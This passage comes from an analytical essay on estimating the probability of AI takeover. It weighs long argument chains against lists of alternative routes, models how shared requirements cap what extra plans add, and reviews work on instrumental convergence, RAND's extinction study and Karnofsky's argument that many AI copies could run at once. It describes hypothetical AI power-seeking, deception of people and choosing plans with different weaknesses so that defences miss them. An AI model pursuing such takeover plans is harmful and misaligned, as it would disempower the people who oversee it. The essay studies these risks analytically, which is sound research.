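More importantly, he accepted that the conditions are correlated. If humanity could solve one of these problems, it would be more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is greater than the product of the separate chances. He said that listing more problems can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be. If there is an 8% chance that humanity turns out competent enough to do everything required, then survival is at least 8% likely, however many conditions are on the list.

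So Soares's figure depends much less on the length of his list than on one judgement about institutional competence. His main evidence is the American government's early response to COVID-19, including its restrictions on private testing. That response was poor in many ways, but scientists also developed vaccines within a year, and neither is much evidence of how people would respond to dangerous AI. Someone with a higher opinion of human institutions could accept every condition on the list and still think survival likely.

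### The multiple-stage fallacy

Long chains can make an event look too improbable, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him about an even chance at each. Six even chances multiply to 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's overall chance at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

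A single surprise can't prove that a forecast was bad, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky's complaint was about the method, and *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes his account of three things that go wrong with it.

The most important error is weak conditioning. The probability for the fifth stage should be Trump's chance of passing it given that he has already got through the first four. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead pictured the candidate he originally expected, somehow still in the race. He added that even people who know the rule tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise affects them less than seeing one.

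People also overlook that there may be several ways to reach a stage, which would make some of the listed steps optional. Yudkowsky did not think this mistake was critical to Silver's forecast, but he had often seen it elsewhere.

Finally, people like to give middling probabilities. If they will say 50% or 80% but hesitate to say 99%, a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by adding more steps.

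A simple model shows how much weak conditioning can matter. Imagine a forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who would get through any stage with 90% probability, and an 80% chance that he is a weak one, who would get through with 40% probability. His chance at the first stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or exactly 50%. But each success makes it more likely that he is a strong candidate, so his chances improve:

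| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Stage 6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster forgets to update | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.6% |
| Forecaster updates after each success | 50% | 58% | 68% | 77% | 83% | 87% | 11% |

Both rows start from the same beliefs about Trump. The estimate in the first row is too low by a factor of seven because it treats him as a new candidate at every stage.

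Shading each probability toward the middle can distort an estimate just as much, even when every step is correctly conditioned on the ones before it. An event that needs ten steps, each with a 99% chance given the earlier ones, has about a 90% chance overall. A cautious person who lowers each step to 90% will get about 35%, even though each estimate looks reasonable on its own.

Soares worries that Carlsmith's 5% estimate mostly reflects the number of premises in his argument. If people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, he says, their estimate for an argument with n steps will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them.

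The two versions of Carlsmith's argument provide a rough test of whether the number of premises distorts the estimate. If he had given each premise about 50%, the three-premise version should have come out at around 12.5%, but both versions gave about 5%. This agreement is weaker evidence in his favour than it would be if he had made the estimates separately, because he tried to keep them consistent and admits that by then he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. Soares ran the same test on himself, and his quick answers gave 77% for the three-premise version and 69% for the six-premise one. He took the difference as a sign that he too had failed to correct fully for the extra steps.

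### The multiplication is still valid

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid for any number of events, though the name "multiple-stage fallacy" can mislead people into thinking otherwise. If the result is wrong, either at least one of the probabilities is wrong or the conclusion didn't require all the events. A critic who accuses Carlsmith of the fallacy therefore has to say which of his six probabilities is too low given the earlier premises, or describe a path to catastrophe that he left out. Soares did both in part when he argued that trillion-dollar disasters would nearly always become total ones and that people might deploy a dangerous system by accident.

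Kaufman had a personal reason to defend the method, since Yudkowsky had called one of his posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen at death would later be revived. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained, and that he had left out alternative paths because he could find only one that was reasonably likely. He was also hardly a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if his estimate had exceeded a threshold he had chosen in advance.

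He did concede two of the points. He agreed that it is very hard to imagine several steps coming true and absorb everything that would follow, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. He also admitted that an early version of his model had so many categories for "other" problems that they gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for unnamed reasons alone.

Still, he thought that breaking a question into steps usually helps. He pointed out that businesses do this all the time to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will click on it, choose a product and pay for it. In his view these estimates do much better than a single guess about the whole process. I think this is a good defence of the method in general but a weaker one of its use for AI takeover, because a business can correct its figures by watching thousands of customers go through each step, while nobody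 has watched even one civilisation go through the steps in Carlsmith's argument.

Carlsmith made the more general point, in his exchange with Soares, that some claims really do have many parts. The claim that you will win the lottery, and then lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, should get a tiny probability, and it would be silly to object to multiplying the probabilities of its parts. He thinks the skill lies in dividing an argument where it naturally divides. If one underlying fact would affect several steps, it is best to make that fact its own step. In Silver's case, one could start by asking whether Trump was a much more effective campaigner than he seemed. The simple model above does this, and it gives a better answer than six separate guesses.

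A short chain can also mislead. Carlsmith notes that using very few premises, or guessing the conclusion directly, can hide how much the conclusion requires. "An AI builds a weapon and uses it" sounds like two steps, but it might involve finding money, hiring people, obtaining materials, passing tests and keeping all of this secret.

### The reverse error

Long lists of alternatives distort estimates in the opposite direction. A small overestimate of each route's chance has little effect on a short list and a very large effect on a long one. Suppose the routes are independent, each has a 1% chance, and an author judges each at 3%:

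| Number of routes | Total if each has a 1% chance | Total if the author says 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% |

Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance when the event has never happened. Yet with a hundred independent routes to takeover, a 1% chance for each makes takeover somewhat more likely than not, while a 3% chance for each makes it nearly certain.

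The habit of avoiding extreme numbers also makes estimates from long lists worse, but it raises them instead of lowering them as it does with chains. People who hesitate to say 99% also hesitate to say 0.01%, because it seems arrogant to be so sure that a route would fail. If a hundred routes each really have a 0.01% chance, the total is about 1%, but someone who gives each of them 1% will get 63%.

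Lists can also count the same possibility more than once. Kaufman gives the example of someone who puts the chance of war at 50%, then gives 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China. These numbers are consistent only if the two wars would always happen together. On a list of takeover routes, "cyberattack", "theft of money" and "control of infrastructure" may look like three separate routes, even though most versions of the second and third begin with the first.

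The error from a long list is harder to catch than the error from a long chain, because authors who use lists seldom write down their numbers. Authors who use chains usually do, as Silver and Carlsmith did, so readers can find the step they disagree with. Yudkowsky's warning about sceptics who keep adding stages applies just as well to a worried author who keeps adding routes.

### Experiments with lists of causes

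Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied how lists affect judgement, using the example of a car that fails to start. They showed participants fault trees, which are diagrams that engineers use to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. The branches included a weak battery and a defective fuel system, with a last branch for all other problems. Participants estimated how often each branch would be the cause. The trees had between four and eight branches, and the researchers varied which causes they showed, how much detail they gave and how they grouped the causes.

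In the main comparison, people who saw the full tree gave 39% in total to the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, and about 8% to "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without those three causes, which now belonged under "all other problems". That branch should have received about 47%, but the second group gave it 14% and assigned most of the missing 39% to the causes still shown.

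The researchers also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two. Adding more detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, investigated why people neglect causes that are missing from a fault tree. People might assume that whoever drew the diagram included everything important, so the researchers varied how credible the experiment's cover story was. They also asked participants to think of causes themselves and to sort causes into branches. They concluded that the main problem was availability: people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and when a branch is missing, nothing prompts them to think of its causes. Ambiguity added to the problem when a cause could fit under more than one branch.

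In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation, which they called support theory. They argued that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a level of support, s(A), which depends on the evidence that comes to mind when someone reads it. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

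s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A covers two cases, A₁ and A₂, then under the theory s(A) will usually be less than s(A₁) + s(A₂), because naming the cases brings more evidence to mind. Tversky and Koehler called naming the cases "unpacking", and it makes the same event seem more likely.

One of their studies asked about causes of death. Participants estimated the chance that a person who had died in the past year had died of various causes, which the researchers described either broadly or in more detail:

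| | Judged as one category | Judged in parts | Total of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | Heart disease 22%, cancer 18%, other natural causes 33% | 73% |
| Unnatural causes | 32% | Accident 32%, homicide 10%, other unnatural causes 11% | 53% |

The totals in the last column add up to 126%, but they should add up to 100% because every death is either natural or unnatural. The estimate for accidents alone was as high as the estimate for all unnatural causes together.

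More than 90% of deaths in the United States are natural, so the detailed list made the first estimate more accurate and the second less accurate. A detailed list can remind people of real possibilities they had overlooked, or it can make rare events seem common. The size of the change doesn't show which has happened.

The car study gives some support to defenders of the argument from many plans. Readers who see one story about an AI that builds a virus will probably give too little weight to routes the story leaves out, just as people in the study did with the missing branches. If critics then refute the virus plan, those readers may lower their estimate too much. Critics can use the same research to argue that dividing cyberattack into six kinds will make it seem more dangerous, even though the actual risk is the same. Neither side can learn from these experiments how many takeover routes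 would work. Researchers could check people's estimates about cars and deaths against known rates, but there are no known rates for AI takeover.

### Survival can be disjunctive too

The word "disjunctive" is ambiguous in the same way. Defenders normally use it to say that there are many ways for humanity to lose. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead list the ways for humanity to survive. In a "technical plateau", scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans research into AI that powerful. In the "alignment" story, extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us. In the "oversight" story, some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable those systems.

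They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Any one slice can protect humanity, so destruction requires all four to fail. To estimate its probability, they multiply the chance that each story fails given that the earlier ones have failed:

| | Technical plateau succeeds | Cultural plateau succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Humanity is destroyed |
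|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each survival story differ by only a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives every story between a 5% and a 25% chance. They put the resulting chance of destruction at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32% (0.75⁴).

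They conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, at least 5%. In their view, each survival story faces serious difficulties, and strong optimists have to be unreasonably confident to estimate a low risk. For example, someone who thinks the two kinds of plateau together have at most an 80% chance of saving us must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance to put the risk no higher than 5%.

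This argument for taking AI risk seriously has the form that Soares distrusts. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is what anyone would get by answering "50%" four times. Adding more survival stories would also lower the estimate. Cappelen and colleagues mention a possible fifth category for any others, and a fifth story with a 50% chance would cut the moderate optimist's figure to about 3%. They discuss some candidates, including a stable conflict in which misaligned AIs keep each other from destroying us, and repeated good luck. They treat most of these as special cases of alignment or oversight, and they expect luck to run out.

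That expectation puts a list inside a chain, because destruction requires all four survival stories to fail, and the oversight story fails if oversight goes wrong even once. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, much longer than Carlsmith's, and argue that even excellent oversight would probably fail at some point. If the risk of failure were 0.1% each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one failure would be about 4% over 45 years and 95% over 3,000 years.

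The 95% has the same weakness as Silver's forecast. Surviving a thousand years of powerful AI would be evidence that humanity's oversight was better than we thought. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the yearly risk is 0.2% and a 50% chance that it is zero. The average risk in the first year is still 0.1%, but the chance of failure over 3,000 years is only about 50%. Cappelen and colleagues could reply that a good record proves little, because they expect AI systems to keep gaining new abilities that the old safety methods don't cover. In their response to critics, they again stress the long period and doubt that humans could deter AIs vastly more powerful than themselves.

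Their estimates also don't measure takeover directly. They cover extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude cases where AI systems hold political power but leave people free in their private lives, which would be a takeover if humans couldn't reverse it. They also include cases where a terrorist group uses AI to destroy humanity, which might involve no takeover.

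Their framing can still affect how people see the problem. Cappelen and colleagues say that it puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive and can't simply call stories of destruction speculative. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, says that a decision-maker who adopts this framing assumes that powerful AI will destroy humanity and asks what might save it, whereas people in most debates assume that humanity will continue and ask what might destroy it.

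Changing the starting point can help people notice possibilities they had missed, but the probabilities of survival and destruction must still add up to 100%. Soares's conditions and the four survival stories can both be true. Humanity might have four ways to survive, each of which needs several things to go right. One of them, oversight, might require people to stop every plan an AI tries, while each of those plans needs all its own steps to work. Calling this structure "disjunctive" describes only one level of it, and people could use the word equally well to argue for survival or for takeover.

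## How shared requirements limit what extra plans add

Twenty plans with a 5% chance each give a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, but only if the plans are independent. An AI's plans probably wouldn't be independent, because one system, or a group of copies of it, would make them all and carry them out against the same people. If it overestimated its ability to deceive humans, for example, that mistake would affect every plan that involved deception.

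### The range of possible answers

However the plans are related, the chance that at least one succeeds can't be lower than the chance of the best plan, and it can't be higher than the sum of all the chances. For two plans, it equals the sum of their chances minus the chance that both succeed, and the subtraction can only make it smaller. The same reasoning works for any number of plans:

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one succeeds) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

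The "min" is there because a probability can't exceed 100%. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) credits the mathematician Maurice Fréchet with proving that nobody can narrow these limits without knowing something about how the events are related. For twenty plans at 5% each, the limits are 5% and 100%.

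Extra plans may add nothing to the chance that at least one succeeds, or each may add its full chance of success. If a building's twenty doors share one electronic lock, which fails one night in twenty and leaves them all open, a burglar who tries every door has a 5% chance of getting in, the same as one who tries a single door. If the doors instead have separate locks, and each night the guard forgets to lock exactly one of them at random, each door still has a 5% chance of being open, but a burglar who tries them all is certain to get in.

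Knowing the direction of the dependence narrows the range. If the failure of some plans never makes the others more likely to succeed, the chance that at least one of the twenty succeeds is between 5% and 64%. If it never makes the others less likely to succeed, the chance is between 64% and 100%. Critics of the argument from many plans in effect claim that the dependence is of the first kind, as with the electronic lock. Defenders sometimes suggest the second kind, as with the forgetful guard. It might arise if a government with a fixed security budget could protect its power grid better only by protecting its laboratories worse.

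When each plan has a tiny chance of success, dependence between plans can lower the chance that at least one works far more than it can raise it. Twenty independent plans at 0.1% each give a combined chance of 1.98%. That would rise only to 2% if no two plans could succeed together, but it would fall to 0.1% if they all succeeded or failed together. Someone defending the case for takeover with very poor plans therefore gains almost nothing by choosing ones that succeed in different circumstances.

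### One requirement behind every plan

Suppose that every plan needs some condition to hold, and call the chance that it holds s. If it doesn't hold, all the plans fail. If it does, each plan succeeds with probability q, and the plans are now independent of each other. The chance that at least one of n plans succeeds is then 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ if the condition holds and zero if it doesn't, so overall

P(at least one succeeds) = s × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

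If all the plans share requirements that are met with probability s, and each plan then has an independent chance q of succeeding, a single plan has a chance of p = s × q. The chance that at least one of n plans succeeds is s × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]. The part in square brackets approaches 1 as n grows, so adding plans can never raise the overall chance above s.

Take s = 0.1 and q = 0.5. A single plan has a 5% chance, exactly as in the earlier example. But twenty plans now give about 10% instead of 64%, and a million plans would also give 10%. Anyone who examined the plans one at a time would find the two cases identical. The table shows how different the totals can be when every plan has the same 5% chance:

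| s | q | 1 plan | 5 plans | 20 plans | 100 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 20% | 44% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 9.7% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Each extra plan also adds much less than the one before. In the 10% row, the first plan adds 5 percentage points, the second adds 2.5 and the third adds 1.25. The first two plans together reach three-quarters of the ceiling.

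After one plan fails, the next one's chance of success drops from 5% to 2.6%, because the failure is evidence that the shared condition may not hold. After three failures, the chance is about 0.7%. If the plans were independent, it would stay at 5%.

In the model, defences against an AI with many plans do more good by lowering s than by lowering q. If the AI has a single plan, halving either one halves the risk. If it has twenty plans, halving q from 50% to 25% leaves the risk at almost exactly 10%, because some plan will probably still work if the condition holds. Halving s lowers the risk to 5%.

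Carlsmith's chain of six premises has much the same structure. The first four premises act as the shared requirements, s, so extra plans alone can't raise his estimate of the probability of takeover above about 14%.

### Two meanings of s

The number s can be the chance that some condition comes about. For example, the AI might need a company to have secured its computers badly. But s can also be the chance, given what we know, that an already settled fact is one way rather than another. Nobody knows whether human society is too resilient for any AI of a given ability to take over, and someone might think there is a 10% chance that takeover is possible at all.

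The ceiling is the same on both readings. In each case, one splits the possibilities into those where the condition holds and those where it doesn't:

P(at least one succeeds) = s × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] + (1 − s) × 0

The calculation is the same whether s comes from a company's unreliability or from the limits of someone's knowledge. A reader who is 90% sure that takeover is impossible can't consistently put its chance above 10%, even if they think an AI could find a thousand plans. If the thousand plans make them want to go higher, they have reason to doubt that they are really 90% sure.

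The readings of s give different results when there are several AIs. Suppose s is 10%, ten developers each build one AI, and each AI has so many plans that it will succeed if the condition holds. If s is the chance that a developer has bad security, and the developers are independent, the chance that at least one AI takes over is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If s is the chance that takeover is possible at all, the total is still 10%, because the same fact determines the outcome for all ten AIs. A low ceiling for one AI is therefore much less reassuring if it comes from a condition that could hold separately for each new AI.

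Many estimates will mix the two. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that takeover is possible and, if it is, a 20% chance that any given developer is careless enough. That also gives s = 10% for one AI. For ten AIs, the total is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45%.

### Motive

A takeover plan needs an AI system that wants to carry it out. If no system seeks takeover, the number of workable plans doesn't matter.

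Philosophers disagree about how likely the motive is. The usual argument for it is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as money, computing power or continued existence, are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents don't pursue everything they would find useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The case for catastrophe also requires AIs to want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it. He argues that neither the usual examples of faulty training nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish this.

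One of his examples applies to the argument from many plans. He imagines choosing whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, so the bad options outnumber the good one, but this makes him hardly any more likely to choose a bad one. Similarly, the existence of many routes to takeover is no reason to think an AI would want to use them. In the model, extra options increase n but do not change s.

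Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers earlier work by Thorstad and others with a limited defence of instrumental convergence. He considers an agent that always chooses the option with the best expected result by its own standards, and asks what an observer could predict without knowing those standards. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a larger set of possible outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes. He proves that, on some precise versions of this definition, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to pick the more powerful position.

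But he also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of situations. An agent that is happy with nearly anything mostly wants protection against a few terrible outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants better odds of a few excellent ones, and these two aims may require different kinds of power. His results predict most when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. They may predict little in a world where many powerful agents limit what each other can do.

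If Tarsney is right about this, an AI's motive to attempt a takeover can depend partly on how many plans it has. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, continued obedience at 0.6 and a failed attempt at 0. It will try only if its overall chance of success is above 60%. It wouldn't try with only one plan that had a 50% chance, but two such plans, if independent, would give it a 75% chance, provided that trying one didn't spoil the other. The second plan would then both raise the chance of success and give the AI enough reason to try. Thorstad's example of the old lady doesn't rule this out, since he would refuse to rob her however easy it was.

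This makes s harder to choose but doesn't remove the ceiling. An AI that valued human freedom enough would rate even a successful takeover below 0.6, so having more plans wouldn't make it want to take over. The total therefore can't exceed the chance that the AI would want to take over if success were guaranteed.

Neither philosopher shows what that chance is. Thorstad criticises arguments that it is high but doesn't show that it is low. He reports that when he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence seeking a cure for cancer, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. That suggests the model recognised what was wrong with the idea, but it is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do if it could gain real power. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AIs will have anything like random goals, and he is unsure whether aligning them will be hard. But he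 points out that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. A shared requirement can therefore limit the chance of takeover and still leave it far too high.

### Common-cause failure in engineering

Engineers met this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. They often install several copies of an important part in case one breaks. If each of three pumps fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three will fail only one time in a million. But a flood, a fire or a mistake by the maintenance crew could disable all three. These are called common-cause failures, which the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines as multiple failures of components from shared root causes.

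A simple way to account for them is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures come from causes that disable every copy at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If one part fails with probability Q, then n copies all fail with a probability of roughly

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

With Q = 1% and β = 10%, two pumps both fail about once in 930 times instead of once in 10,000, and three all fail about once in 1,000 times instead of once in a million. A fourth pump would add nearly no protection, because the first term, βQ, doesn't shrink as n grows. Ferson and colleagues describe how the risk to a whole system can "degenerate" into the risk of one common cause, and report that in practice such causes often matter more than random breakdowns.

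The AI's plans are like the pumps in that only one of them has to work, but a takeover plan nearly always fails, whereas a pump nearly always works. In the example with s = 0.1 and q = 0.5, each plan fails 95% of the time, and 90 of those 95 percentage points are cases where the shared condition doesn't hold. β is therefore about 95% (90/95), which is why extra plans help so little.

United Airlines Flight 232 is a well-known case of a common cause defeating redundancy. The aircraft, a DC-10, had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, so the pilots could lose one or two and still steer. On 19 July 1989, a disk in the tail engine broke apart in flight and disabled all three. Losing all three had seemed so unlikely that the aircraft had no backup controls and the pilots had no emergency procedure.

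The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, acknowledges that uncertainties in its modelling could also, in some cases, lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure. Analysts usually group parts that have a similar purpose, manufacturer or maintenance, for example, but similar parts don't necessarily fail together. Similar takeover plans may not fail together either, since two cyberattacks may depend on different weaknesses. Very different plans may still share a requirement, as when a cyberattack and a political campaign both depend on the same stolen money.

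### Choosing plans with different weaknesses

Flight 232's crew still had one means of control that didn't use hydraulics. With help from an off-duty flight instructor on board, they steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City. The aircraft crashed as it landed and 112 people died, but 184 survived. The throttles helped because they weren't vulnerable to the same damage as the hydraulics, whereas another hydraulic system running past the same engine might have been no help at all.

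Defenders can reply to the shared-requirement model that a capable AI would understand common causes of failure at least as well as engineers do. On this view, it would look for plans with different weaknesses, so that whatever stopped one would leave the others intact, rather than choose twenty that all depended on the same laboratory.

This reply has some force, and the model can include it. Suppose the requirements common to every plan have a 50% chance of being met, and the plans fall into families, each with a further requirement that has a 20% chance of being met. Suppose all these requirements are independent. An AI with unlimited plans from one family has at most a 10% chance of success. If it has plenty of good plans in each of five families, its chance rises to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 34%. This large increase comes from adding families, not from adding plans within a family.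 Even with a hundred families, the AI's chance of success can't exceed the 50% chance that the common requirements are met.

How much the AI gains therefore depends on which requirements it can avoid by choosing differently:

| What a plan might need | Could the AI choose a plan that doesn't need it? |
|---|---|
| A pathogen or another particular weapon | Yes |
| A stolen copy of its own weights | Yes, if it can act from where it already runs or if people release it |
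| Long secrecy | Sometimes, if it can gain power openly and lawfully |
| Electricity, computer hardware and physical work | No, but it can choose who or what supplies them |
| Some advantage over the people opposing it | No, but it can look for weaker opponents or use slower methods |
| An AI that wants to take over | No |
| A world in which takeover is possible | No |

The defender's reply works well for the requirements near the top, which critics of particular stories usually attack, but not at all for the last two. An AI starts choosing plans only once it has a motive, so having more plans to choose from can't explain where the motive came from, although better odds might persuade an AI that was already tempted. If takeover is impossible, every plan will fail, though for different reasons.

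The requirements in the middle are harder to judge, because the AI can meet them in different ways. It could pay people to maintain its servers, trick them into it, or wait until robots can do the work. These options are partly independent because each has its own difficulties, but in every case something has to keep the servers running.

Variety also has drawbacks. An AI would presumably start with its best plans, so the ones it added to avoid a common weakness would often be worse. All of them would still come from the same planner, so if the AI misunderstood how governments behave in a crisis, or overestimated its own abilities, the same error could affect plans that otherwise had nothing in common. It might not be able to correct for the error, because it wouldn't know about it.

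Critics have to show that a supposed requirement really is one. Suppose that when the condition in the first example doesn't hold, each plan still has a 0.1% chance of success, and that these chances are independent. With twenty plans, the total rises from 10% to about 12%. With a thousand, it rises to about 67%, and adding more plans would bring it close to 100%. The argument that almost every plan needs the condition is therefore strong against an AI with a few plans but weak against one with thousands, unless the exceptions also share a requirement.

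The value of s can also change for reasons unrelated to the AI's planning. Someone might deliberately train or instruct an AI to seek power, which would supply the motive. Companies might build robots and automated factories for ordinary commercial reasons, and an AI that once needed human workers might no longer need them. A ceiling of 10% this year might therefore be different in ten years, even if nobody has thought of a new plan.

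## What the proposed routes to takeover would require

An extra plan raises the chance of takeover only if it might work, and nearly all the probabilities in the examples so far are invented. Nobody can measure such probabilities directly, but researchers can work out what a plan would need and test whether AI systems have it.

### RAND's study of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examines how an AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who led the project and worked with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then looked for a scenario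 that would disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

The team studied nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's warheads, of which there are at least 12,000, some people would probably survive and could repopulate.

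Vermeer and his colleagues couldn't tell whether pathogens were a likely extinction threat, but they couldn't rule it out. The main obstacle is that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

The RAND team worried most about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Speeding up ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that this is "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team added that it was unclear what an AI would contribute.

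The team therefore ruled out one method of the three. Vermeer's own summary is that extinction would be very hard for an AI to achieve but is not absurd, and he bases the first part mostly on what the methods have in common. In every case, the team concluded, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
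- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer writes that an attempt would fail if any of the four capabilities were missing. This supports the critics' claim that very different plans share requirements, and a shared requirement limits the total probability of success no matter how many plans there are. If each capability had a 50% chance of being present given the ones before it, that probability would be at most about 6%. But RAND's team gave no such numbers, and Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

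The team also wrote that a capable attacker might use several methods together, and that people who survived one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. The usual formula for many plans leaves this out because it treats plans as alternatives, each of which succeeds or fails by itself. If two methods that would each fail alone could succeed together, judging them one at a time underestimates the danger.

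### Why control is easier than extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these risks, objected that RAND had used the wrong threshold. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one death for every 8,000 people in the country.

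The comparison shows that a conqueror can take control without coming close to wiping out the population, but it makes taking control look too easy. The German army had already invaded the Netherlands, and it had soldiers and officials to run the country afterwards. An AI would need some equivalent. The occupation also ended after five years, whereas a takeover would be permanent.

Still, the Observatory is right that RAND's findings don't apply to takeover. RAND's team ruled out extinction from nuclear war, but an AI that could launch nuclear weapons might be able to frighten governments into obeying it without being able to kill everyone. According to the Observatory, the team did regard two of the three ways AI might bring about nuclear use as serious risks.

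Two of the four requirements also change. An AI seeking control doesn't need to aim to kill everyone, and it doesn't need to run without people if it can make them keep working. It can also use routes that wouldn't cause extinction, such as owning most of the economy, which might be enough to decide what happens to everyone.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) deal with losses of this kind in a later RAND report, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They recommend that governments and organisations track how many members of "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement settles a decision, are still human. They also want organisations to check whether they could return decisions to people if they had to. That ability depends on maintaining the necessary expertise and institutions, and humans can lose it without anyone dying.

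Takeover is harder than extinction in one respect, because an AI that leaves billions of people alive has to prevent them from regaining control indefinitely. Some routes to extinction are also poor ways to rule people, such as heating the planet until nobody can live on it. A finding about one outcome therefore needs a further argument before it can be applied to the other. The Observatory argues that takeover could lead to extinction because an AI with lasting control could later kill everyone by any method and at any speed. At that point, the chance of extinction would depend mostly on the AI's goals.

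### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could take over without the extraordinary weapons or methods of manipulation that appear in some takeover stories and that many people doubt it could invent. In the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he imagines AIs that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer, and no more, but he claims there would be a great many of them.

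Developers use far more computing power to train a model than to run one copy of it. Once they have finished training, they can use the same computers to run many copies. Karnofsky took rough figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needs of future AI by comparison with the human brain. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ calculations and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ calculations per second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the number of copies that could run for a year is

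10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 300 million

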